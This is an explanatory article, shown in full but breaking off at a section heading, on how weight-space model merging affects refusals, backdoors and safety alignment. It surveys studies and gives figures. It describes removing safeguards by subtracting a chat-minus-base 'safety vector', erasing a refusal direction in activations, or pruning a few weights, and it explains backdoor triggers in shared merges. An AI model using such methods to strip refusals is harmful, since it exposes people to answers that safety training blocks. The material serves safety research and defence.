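# Safety in Merged Models: Refusals, Backdoors, Repair and Attack in Weight Space

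## How model weights are merged and what safety means for a merged model

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. It requires no further training. For example, averaging the weights of a language model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at chemistry often produces a model that is decent at both. The merged model is the same size as each original and takes the same compute to run, whereas an ensemble runs several models and combines their answers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to two findings of 2018: low-loss curves connect separately trained networks, and averaging successive checkpoints of one training run gives a network that generalises better.

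Most language models that companies release have also gone through safety alignment, training that makes a model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its effects are stored in the weights along with skills such as chemistry, and merging alters both with the same arithmetic. A merge can weaken safety alignment, carry over a hidden behaviour that someone planted in one of the original models, or restore safety that later training eroded.

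### The merging formula

Almost every merge starts from a base model, the shared model that developers fine-tuned, each in their own way, to get the models that go into the merge. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of data.) Write W₀ for the weights of the base model and Wᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model. The task vector τᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made, weight by weight:

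τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

To merge n models, one multiplies each task vector by a number λᵢ, its merging coefficient, and adds the results to the base:

W(merged) = W₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector (a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's) by a coefficient and adds the results to the base weights. Linear averaging is the special case in which every coefficient is 1/n, so the base cancels out and the merged weights are the mean of the n fine-tuned models' weights. A negative coefficient subtracts a task vector, which people use to remove a behaviour. The coefficients can be tuned by hand or found by an automatic search that tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen test.

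One of three common refinements is SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), which blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either vector, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, take SLERP's success as a sign that error often rises less along the arc than along the straight line.

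TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") is meant to keep task vectors from interfering with one another. It first trims each task vector by setting all but the largest changes to zero. For each weight, it then chooses a direction, up or down, by consensus across the models. Finally, it drops the changes in the opposite direction and averages the rest.

DARE ("drop and rescale") drops a random share of the changes in each task vector and scales up the rest. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, so that the expected change in each weight stays the same. Users often apply TIES to the result, a combination called DARE-TIES.

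The newer methods are not reliably better. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged random subsets of two to twelve fine-tunes, drawn from twelve public fine-tunes for each of four base models. Across sixteen benchmarks, task arithmetic was the only method that reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, which must be partly because they scaled its update by 0.1 and the task-arithmetic update by 1.

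### Why the models must share a base

Adding weights position by position makes sense only if the same position does the same job in each network. This usually isn't true of networks trained separately from random starting points. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer with n units has n! possible orders. Separately trained networks end up with unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one base avoid this problem because each unit largely keeps the role it acquired in the original training.

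The technical name for the favourable case is linear mode connectivity: all models on the straight line between two sets of weights perform about as well as the two ends. To test for it, one computes the loss (the error that training tries to minimise) at every point

W(α) = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the loss of the worse end. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly connected. Song and Zheng also show that the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most (β/8)·‖W₁ − W₂‖², where β measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound. Fine-tuning tends to move weights only a little, so models with a common base are close together and the bound stays small.

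*Model Merging* (2026) states that merging arbitrary models is not feasible. Its experiments used 27 public fine-tunes of a single base model, Mistral-7B. Some methods align the hidden units of unrelated networks before averaging them, but Goddard and colleagues noted in 2024 that these had not matched the adoption or success of merging models with a common starting point. Even with a shared base, very different training settings can push two fine-tunes far enough apart for a barrier to appear between them. Song and Zheng list as an open question why large language models stay so well connected after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

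The loss in this definition is an average over a particular dataset, normally ordinary task data. If that dataset contains few or no harmful requests, a merged model on the line can have low loss and still have lost most of its refusals.

### Averaging four models

Suppose four people each fine-tune the same base model and somebody averages the results, so every merging coefficient is 1/4. Take a single weight that is 0.50 in the base model.

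- If all four fine-tunes raised it by 0.08, the merged value is 0.50 + ¼ × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.58. The change keeps its full size.
- If one fine-tune raised it by 0.08 and the other three left it alone, the merged value is 0.50 + ¼ × 0.08 = 0.52. The change shrinks to a quarter.

In general, averaging n models keeps k/n of the size of a change that k of them share, and cancels equal changes in opposite directions. This is the reason for much of the optimism about merging: refusal training shared by all the models should survive, and a hidden behaviour planted by only one contributor should fade. Averaging doesn't shrink safety already present in the base model, because that safety isn't part of a task vector, but a fine-tune that damaged it will pass some of the damage on to the merged model.

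But the fractions depend on the coefficients. If all four are 1, as in Hitit and colleagues' task arithmetic runs, merging adds the unique change at full size and the shared change at four times its size, so the merged value is 0.82.

Scaling a weight change to a quarter also does not necessarily scale the resulting behaviour to a quarter, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, suppose a unit fires only when its weight times its input exceeds 1. With an input of 1 and a base weight of 0.8, it does not fire. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 1.2, the unit fires, but a quarter of that change gives a weight of 0.9, which is too low. If fine-tuning instead raises the weight to 2.8, a quarter of the change gives 1.3, and the unit still fires. Depth adds to the effect, because when a behaviour depends on the product of two changes in successive layers, cutting each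 change to a quarter cuts the product to a sixteenth.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, got both outcomes from one merge. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, twice. One version learned to refuse, from a large collection of adversarial prompts written to slip past safety training. The other learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. They then averaged the two with coefficients of one half:

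| Model | Adversarial prompts refused | Harm grades correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned to grade | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Linear average of the two | 81.1% | 12.7% |

Averaging halved both task vectors. The averaged model kept about 88% of the gain in refusals over the base model and about 16% of the gain in grading. Guessing among the four levels would score 25%, so the merged model probably failed to give a grade much of the time. SLERP gave nearly identical results because the models' weights pointed in such similar directions that mergekit, the merging software, treats SLERP's arc as a straight line.

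Choudhary and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the refusal task vector was four to five times larger than the grading vector in every layer, while their directions hardly conflicted. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. When they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number as the grading model, most of its largest weight changes disappeared, but the linear average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. They also tested only one pair of fine-tunes of a one-billion-parameter model, merged at one setting of the coefficients.

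### Measuring safety

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help." The harmful response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Lower is better, but a model that refuses everything scores zero and is useless, so we also need to measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In the experiment above, the model trained to refuse refused 26.2% of harmless prompts, the base model 7.1% and the average of the two fine-tunes 19.0%.

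A model can refuse very few adversarial prompts without giving harmful answers. The grading model refused only 0.8% of them, so counting every other reply as harmful would give it a harmful response rate above 99%. Presumably it was replying with harm grades, as it was trained to do, and not helping with the requests. A careful evaluation therefore checks whether the reply is harmful as well as whether it contains a refusal.

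A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase for a language model or a small patch in the corner of a picture for an image classifier. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs would attract suspicion.

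The harmful response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, while the attack success rate is how often a backdoor planted in the model produces the attacker's intended output when triggered. The two are easily confused, partly because research on jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of refusing) often calls the first one the attack success rate. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the model answers 6, which is a harmful response rate of 3%. Someone who knows the trigger then adds it to the same requests, and the model answers 190, which is an attack success rate of 95%. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the 3%. The attacker's aim may also have nothing to do with harmful requests, such as making the model mislabel a photograph, and then the harmful response rate doesn't measure the attack.

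### How community merges get made

Hobbyists and small companies make many of the merges in circulation, commonly with mergekit, a free tool from Arcee that works on weight files alone. The user writes a short text file, called a recipe, that lists the models, method and coefficients. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), mergekit then loads each model, matches the blocks of weights by name and applies the chosen method.

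Mergekit loads only the blocks it needs at each moment, and Goddard and colleagues report that it runs on a laptop with no graphics processor. They also offer a web version in which a user uploads a recipe, clicks a button and finds the finished model in a repository on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The user doesn't have to write code or prompt the merged model before publishing it.

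When people test a merged model, they mostly test its abilities. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their SLERP merge scored 39.2% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 38.4% for Meditron and 35.9% for the chat model, and it beat both on a broad test of general knowledge. All six benchmarks in the comparison measure knowledge or reasoning, so even a complete loss of refusals would not have shown up in the results.

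Good counts of merges are scarce. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges "considerably more rare" than the other derivatives, which are fine-tunes, quantised copies (the same weights stored at lower precision) and adapters. An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a small low-rank weight update that people train and share separately from the model it modifies. The comparison relies on what uploaders declare, so it misses any merge whose maker did not list the parent models.

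Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that mergekit had produced thousands of merged models. Hugging Face's site has grown a great deal since then. The company counted more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), and The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the company's mid-year report, reports 2.96 million by August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a recent count of the merges among them, so the evidence supports only a claim of at least thousands.

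Merged models are also used in further merges. The account behind Hugging Face's *MergeFuel* page publishes models meant only as ingredients. Its owner has checked that they run and invites visitors to merge them, train them or "do whatever". Laufer and colleagues found lines of descent on Hugging Face nearly 40 generations long.

Someone at the end of such a line knows little about the models being merged. The main source is the model card, a description written by the uploader. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards labeled as automatically generated. The person merging typically has a model's name, some benchmark scores and a claimed base model. It is often unclear what data the model was fine-tuned on and whether it still refuses what its base refused. An attacker who planted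 a backdoor trigger will not have disclosed it on the card.

Even well-known models vary widely in how safely they answer, the one item in that list that is easy to test. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) scored several public models before merging them, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, got 97.9. OpenBioLLM-8B, which people download for its knowledge of biology, got 48.3.

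## What happens to refusals when models are merged

Hammoud and colleagues merged those two models to see whether the result would refuse like the chat model or answer like the biology model. They also merged Mistral-7B-Instruct, another general chat model, with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a specialist in science and mathematics. In each pair, the chat model gives safer answers and the specialist scores higher on its subject.

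The safety test uses 1,733 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of safe answers, so Mistral's 91.5% means a harmful response rate of 8.5%.

### Merging a safe model with a less safe one

The researchers first ran a grid search, trying a fixed set of coefficients for each merging method and keeping the merge with the highest accuracy on the specialist's subject. They also used EvoMM, a search that tries a batch of random settings, keeps the best and samples new ones close to it. EvoMM scored each candidate on 1,000 subject questions that the parent models had written and answered. Neither procedure checked whether the merged model still refused any requests.

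The table gives the percentage of safe answers. Each range covers TIES, DARE-TIES and, for the pairs, SLERP. The last column gives the results after the researchers added refusals to the EvoMM search.

| Models merged | Parents | Grid search | EvoMM, subject questions only | EvoMM, subject questions and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7–75.1 | 60.6–71.9 | 77.6–78.3 |
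| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 82.3–89.3 | 79.8–86.0 | 90.7–96.1 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 72.8–76.5 | 48.3–49.1 | 76.6–81.1 |

Every merge was less safe than the chat model that went into it, but the size of the loss is hard to predict from the parents' safety scores. Mistral and MAmmoTH have an average safety score of 78.2%, and their grid-search merges scored three to five points lower. OpenBioLLM is much less safe than MAmmoTH, yet merging it with Llama 3 gave scores of 82.3% to 89.3%, well above that pair's average of 73.1%.

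Choosing coefficients on subject questions alone reduced safety the most. With DARE-TIES, the merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH gave safe answers to 60.6% of the prompts, fewer than either parent. It was also less accurate on science questions than the grid-search merge, at 51.7% compared with 53.3%. The three-model merges gave safe answers to about 49% of the prompts, about 16 points below the least safe of their parents.

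A merge can probably end up less safe than all its parents because refusing depends on many weights working together. When scaled-down changes from several models are added together, the result may not reproduce any one parent's way of refusing. EvoMM's search did not penalise such combinations, so it could select one that did well on the subject questions.

Poor biology questions also caused some of the loss. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated questions with real ones, the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, about the level of the grid search, even though the search still included no refusals. They didn't repeat this check on the merges that scored below all their parents, so we don't know how much of those larger losses came from the questions.

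The researchers also found the problem in mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a publicly available merge of seven models. People had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Its parents gave safe answers to between 61.8% and 93.0% of the prompts, with an average of 77.5%. The merge did so for only 53.0%, and it wasn't consistently better than its parents at anything else.

### Adding refusals to the coefficient search

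The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat refusing as one more skill for the search to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, and all the parents answer them. Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals, and the researchers keep one at random for each question. They drop any question that no parent refused. EvoMM then looks for the coefficients that minimise

L = L(refusals) + α · L(subject)

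Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is high when the merged model assigns a low probability to the example answers. The number α, set to 0.3, controls how much the subject counts relative to the refusals. The search adjusts only the coefficients and a few settings of the merging method, such as the share of changes that TIES keeps. It can recover refusals that a parent model already has but can't teach new ones.

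This worked best for Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM. The DARE-TIES merge reached 96.1%, within two points of Llama 3 alone, and it answered 73.8% of biology questions correctly, more than either parent. The merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH also improved, but at 78.3% it was still 13 points short of Mistral. For three models merged with TIES, the new search scored 76.6% and the plain grid search 76.5%, so the refusals only made up for what the subject-only search had lost.

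The method takes little compute. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and 200 questions of each kind worked nearly as well as 1,000. The balance between the two losses matters more. Raising α to 1 cut the safe answers in the Llama 3 merge from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving its biology accuracy. Doubling the number of search steps raised safe answers to 97.3% but lowered biology accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%.

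Adding refusals gained only 1.5 to 3 points with LM-Cocktail, a simpler method that weights each parent by how well it predicts the example answers. LM-Cocktail sets these weights without testing a merged model, so it can't detect when a particular combination breaks refusals.

There are two reasons to treat the gains with some caution. The researchers used Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals for the search and to score the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect wording that this classifier tends to rate as safe. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Their accuracy tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which wouldn't show whether a merged model had started refusing harmless requests.

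The remedy also requires at least one parent that refuses well. If every parent answers a harmful question, that question is left out of the data and has no effect on the search. Hammoud and colleagues therefore recommend testing the safety of every parent before merging.

### When refusal survives and another skill is lost

In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-3-1B-IT, the linear average of a refusing model and a harm-grading model kept most of the refusals but lost most of the grading ability. Models merged with the other methods behaved similarly, refusing 81.1% to 85.3% of adversarial prompts and correctly grading at most 12.9%.

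They attribute this to the greater length, or norm, of the refusal task vector. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Across layers, it ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 for refusal and from 0.20 to 0.35 for grading. The two vectors were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Refusal training probably changed the weights more because it used about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for grading.

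Length matters most for TIES, because both its trimming and its choice of direction favour large changes. Where the two models' changes differed in direction, TIES chose the refusing model's direction 73.5% of the time. The merged model graded only 0.6% of prompts correctly. It also refused 25.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 26.2% for the refusing model, so it was nearly a copy of that model.

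Choudhary and colleagues reran the experiment with refusal training cut to 9,000 examples, which tests this explanation. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that were refused and the percentage of harm grades that were correct.

| Model | Refused, full data | Graded, full data | Refused, matched data | Graded, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model alone | 88.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.4 |
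| Linear average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 58.8 | 10.5 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 0.6 | 69.2 | 0.4 |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 20.0 |

The smaller refusal update made refusals more fragile. The linear average kept about 62% of the refusing model's gain over the base model's 28.7% refusal rate, down from about 88%. DARE-TIES went from keeping nearly all of the gain to keeping almost none. So even in this experiment, refusals survived merging only under some conditions.

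Grading was still below chance in every merge, even DARE-TIES. The authors nonetheless interpret the rerun as causal support for their account, with the caveat that the retrained model was also worse at refusing before merging. They suggest rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which would change their size without changing the training.

A simpler control would be to add half of the grading vector to the base model without any refusal vector. If grading still collapsed, the cause would be the halving and not competition from refusals. The grading model has to produce one of four exact labels, which the base model almost never does, so half the update may be too little.

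Choudhary and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, to estimate which ones each model needed for its own task. After linear averaging, the merged model still needed 13 of the 30 heads that only the grading model had needed, and 14 of the 17 that only the refusing model had needed. With matched data this difference mostly disappeared, but grading still failed, so the surviving heads can't have been serving their original function. They want to see the experiment repeated with methods designed to avoid such conflicts, such as LED-Merging, which is meant to locate clashing updates and keep them apart.

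### Merging models that are all aligned

In the losses described so far, at least one parent refused poorly. When all the parents refuse well, the merged model seems to refuse most plain harmful requests too. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, started from six chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each one on five harmless datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics, then merged the resulting models two at a time.

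In the paper's main comparison, the harmful response rate on direct requests was 0.0% for all six families. A second test, on a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, gave average rates between 0 and 0.04. The paper doesn't state the unit for these rates, so the highest could mean 4% or 0.04%. It describes the rates for both the merges and their parents as near zero.

One reason is that the base model was a safety-trained chat model, and merging doesn't shrink what is in the base. The fine-tuning was also light, a single pass through the data at a low learning rate, so the task vectors were presumably short. Mistral and MAmmoTH were a harder case because MAmmoTH itself gave many unsafe answers.

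These results cover only direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model. They also don't cover parent models built to pass safety tests on their own but fail them once merged.

Refusals can also survive when only one parent has safety training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) merged a safety-tuned model with a general one and compared the result with a single model trained on a mixture of safety and general data. Compared with the single model, TIES reduced harm by 10.4%, and linear merging improved general performance by 8.6%. SLERP reduced harm by 3.1% and improved general performance by 7%. Some of the other methods improved one measure but worsened the other. The paper also reports gains on both measures from merging models trained in different languages, each on such a mixture.

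*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) tested models along the straight line between two parents that had learned safety in different ways. One had ordinary supervised training on safe answers, and the other had a stronger method based on unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. Jailbreak success fell gradually towards the stronger parent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. An average of the two should therefore be safer than the weaker parent but less safe than the stronger one.

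### Moving a chat model back toward its base

Developers often publish a chat model along with the base model it came from. The base has little or no safety training, but there are respectable reasons to mix some of it back in. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, tends to make models overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that merging a chat model with its base reduced this overconfidence and sometimes made the model more accurate than either parent. They varied a coefficient λ between the two:

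W(λ) = (1 − λ) · W(base) + λ · W(chat)

They also ran two safety tests at each step. One was ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, on which higher scores are safer.

| Share of chat weights (λ) | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Mixing in 10% of the base model lowered both models' safety scores by about 25 points or more. Gemma's instruction-following score barely changed over the same step, from 77.1% to 76.2% in the SLERP merges, so testing only for usefulness would have missed the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a default for accuracy and calibration, but at that setting Gemma scored no better on ToxiGen than its base model.

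These figures are weak evidence about refusals, because ToxiGen measures toxicity. Gemma's score also stays within 0.1 points of the base model's from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, which suggests it has hit a floor in the test. Scores on the second safety test, WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, changed by only a few points. That is unsurprising, since safety training mostly changes what a model will write and leaves its knowledge in place.

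In an earlier study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusals along the line between the weights of Llama-2-7B and its chat version, sending 80 harmful requests to the model at each step. The base model was less safe, but safety stayed level close to the chat end. They then moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and found what they call a safety basin. Within a certain distance the models refused as before, and beyond it refusals collapsed almost immediately. General ability declined gradually, and the models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing.

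It isn't clear how to reconcile this flat region with the sudden drop on ToxiGen. The two studies used different models and tested different things. Peng and colleagues also counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, which could hide a decline. *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a merging method meant to keep refusals, describes merged models that open with a brief refusal and then give part of the harmful answer. A phrase search would count that as a refusal. Peng and colleagues note a similar error in their own study, where the base model sometimes repeated its safety instructions and their detector counted that as a refusal.

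Mixing in the base is the same operation as subtraction. The formula above can be rewritten as

W(λ) = W(chat) − (1 − λ) · [W(chat) − W(base)]

The difference in square brackets is a safety vector, which is a task vector that carries safety alignment. This one also carries everything else the chat model learned in training beyond its base model. Subtracting it removes safeguards. The operation requires both sets of weights but no training or harmful data, so outsiders can't do it to a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

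Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk where the base model is already public, since a merge should be at least as safe as its base. Their results only partly support this claim, because all nine Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, though the difference may be noise. The comparison also leaves out usefulness. Gemma's base model followed instructions correctly 19.4% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the merge with λ = 0.9. A model that follows instructions well and has weaker safeguards could help someone do harm in ways the base model couldn't.

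Adding extra alignment isn't a safe way to compensate either. When Hu and colleagues raised λ above 1, instruction-following accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

### What predicts whether refusals survive

If all the parents refuse well and come from the same chat model, their merge will probably refuse plain harmful requests too. If any parent is unsafe, the parents' safety scores are a poor guide to how much safety the merge will lose. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, no merge was safer than its safest parent, and some were less safe than their least safe parent. Either way, the merge itself needs to be tested.

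Relative update size probably matters too, but there is less evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from one pair of fine-tunes of a small model, and the matched-data rerun changed other things besides size. Hammoud and colleagues don't report the lengths of their task vectors, so we can't check whether MAmmoTH did more damage than OpenBioLLM because its vector was longer. But anyone with the weight files can compute these lengths before merging. If a fine-tune with weak refusals has moved several times further from the base than the others, that is a reason to lower its coefficient.

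The best-supported influence on whether a merged model refuses harmful requests is what its merging coefficients were tuned for. When Hammoud and colleagues changed only the data that EvoMM used, keeping the same parent models and merging methods, the share of safe answers rose by 5 to 33 percentage points. If the tuning data contains no harmful requests, the coefficient search can't measure whether a merged model refuses them.

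Including safety in the tuning may still not be enough if safety counts for little in the overall score. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard test for merges in five domains, which are safety, mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding and instruction following. Its safety tests cover refusals of harmful requests and include XSTest, which also checks for over-refusal. For each domain, it divides the merged model's score by that of the specialist model trained for that domain, then averages the five results. A merge that matches the specialists in four domains but keeps only half of the safety specialist's score would get (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9 overall, beating a merge that kept 88% of the specialist's score in every domain.

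## Whether safety occupies a separable part of the weights

The difference in weights between a chat model and its base carries more than safety. Several merging methods are therefore designed to isolate the part of the weights that carries only safety, so that they can protect or copy it without affecting the rest. This works only if such a part exists.

According to the safety-subspace hypothesis, a small number of weight directions carry safety behaviour and little else. A subspace is a set of directions in which the weights can move, much as the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of it. If the hypothesis is right, training that makes a model safer or less safe should move the weights mainly along those directions, and training on an unrelated subject such as mathematics should hardly move the weights along them.

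Two other claims sound similar and have better support:

- A single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed.
- Refusals depend on a small set of weights, and removing those weights stops the model from refusing.

Neither claim implies the hypothesis. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that to refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is harmful and write a suitable reply. Damage to any of these abilities could stop the refusal, but a model also needs to understand requests and write replies when the request is harmless.

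The main evidence for all three claims dates from 2024 and comes from models that are now old.

### A direction in the activations

For each word or word fragment in the prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for refusals in the residual stream.

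They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and position after the instruction gives its own version of r. The version used for each model is the one that controlled refusals best on a separate set of prompts.

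Erasing the part of the activations along r stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding r to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Erasing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

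The direction doesn't account for every refusal. Without it, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in a standard test, but to only 22.6% when they came with the model's usual system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues also caution that r may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

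For merging, the larger problem is that r is a direction in the activations, not the weights. Layers throughout the network write to the residual stream, so making the same change permanent requires altering weights throughout the network. Refusal can therefore be one-dimensional in the activations without being confined to a small part of the weights.

### Weights that refusals depend on

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, Wei and colleagues estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. They then picked out weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the ordinary answers.

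Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its harmful response rate from 0% to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. The tests are mostly multiple choice and guessing would score about 38%, so this loss is larger than it sounds.

A second method, which removes directions from each weight matrix rather than single weights, separated safety from ordinary ability more cleanly. It chooses directions that matter for refusals and are perpendicular to those that matter most for ordinary answers. Removing six such directions per matrix, out of 4,096, gave a harmful response rate of 71% on plain requests and left accuracy at 58%.

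This is the best early evidence that something in the weights is specific to safety, but it appears only after the search excludes everything important for ordinary answers. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusals without that exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important direction had almost the same effect. So the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for nearly everything else the model does.

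Wei and colleagues also tried to protect refusals by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the harmful response rate rose to 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with 67% of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism, in which case preserving that mechanism would not be enough to keep the model safe.

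### Projecting an update onto the alignment difference

Fine-tuning a chat model with a LoRA adapter can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) applies the subspace idea to repair the adapter afterwards, without further training, by keeping only the part of its update that lies in a "safety-aligned subspace".

The subspace comes from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart, taken separately for each layer:

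V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

V is a safety vector of the kind described earlier. To project an update Δ onto the directions in V, one uses

P = UUᵀ and Δ′ = PΔ

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span V. The projection keeps the part of Δ that is a combination of those directions and discards the rest.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, and alignment changed them by V = (4, 3). V has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is u = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose fine-tuning then changes the weights by Δ = (1, 2).

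- The amount of Δ along u is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.
- The part to keep is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2).
- The part to discard is (1, 2) − (1.6, 1.2) = (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to u.

The repaired layer therefore moves by (1.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 2).

Hsu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data and then projected was about as safe as the original aligned model. When the data mixed harmless and malicious examples, the projection limited the damage and preserved performance on the intended task. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as projecting only the layers where the update's similarity to the alignment difference falls below a threshold. SafeMERGE, a later repair method, uses the same comparison to decide which layers to merge.

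The results don't establish that the subspace carries safety, because the projection keeps any update along the subspace, whatever its sign. An update of (−4, −3) would cancel the alignment exactly, but the projection leaves it unchanged because it lies entirely along u. Projection can remove harm only if harmful fine-tuning moves the weights mostly outside the subspace, whereas the safety-subspace hypothesis predicts that training which damages safety moves them mostly inside it.

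SaLoRA does roughly the opposite of Safe LoRA. It confines updates to directions perpendicular to existing safety features, and its developers also report that alignment survives. Both methods discard part of the fine-tuning update, and a smaller update should do less damage whichever part is removed. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by comparing safety subspaces with random ones.

### Testing for a subspace that carries only safety

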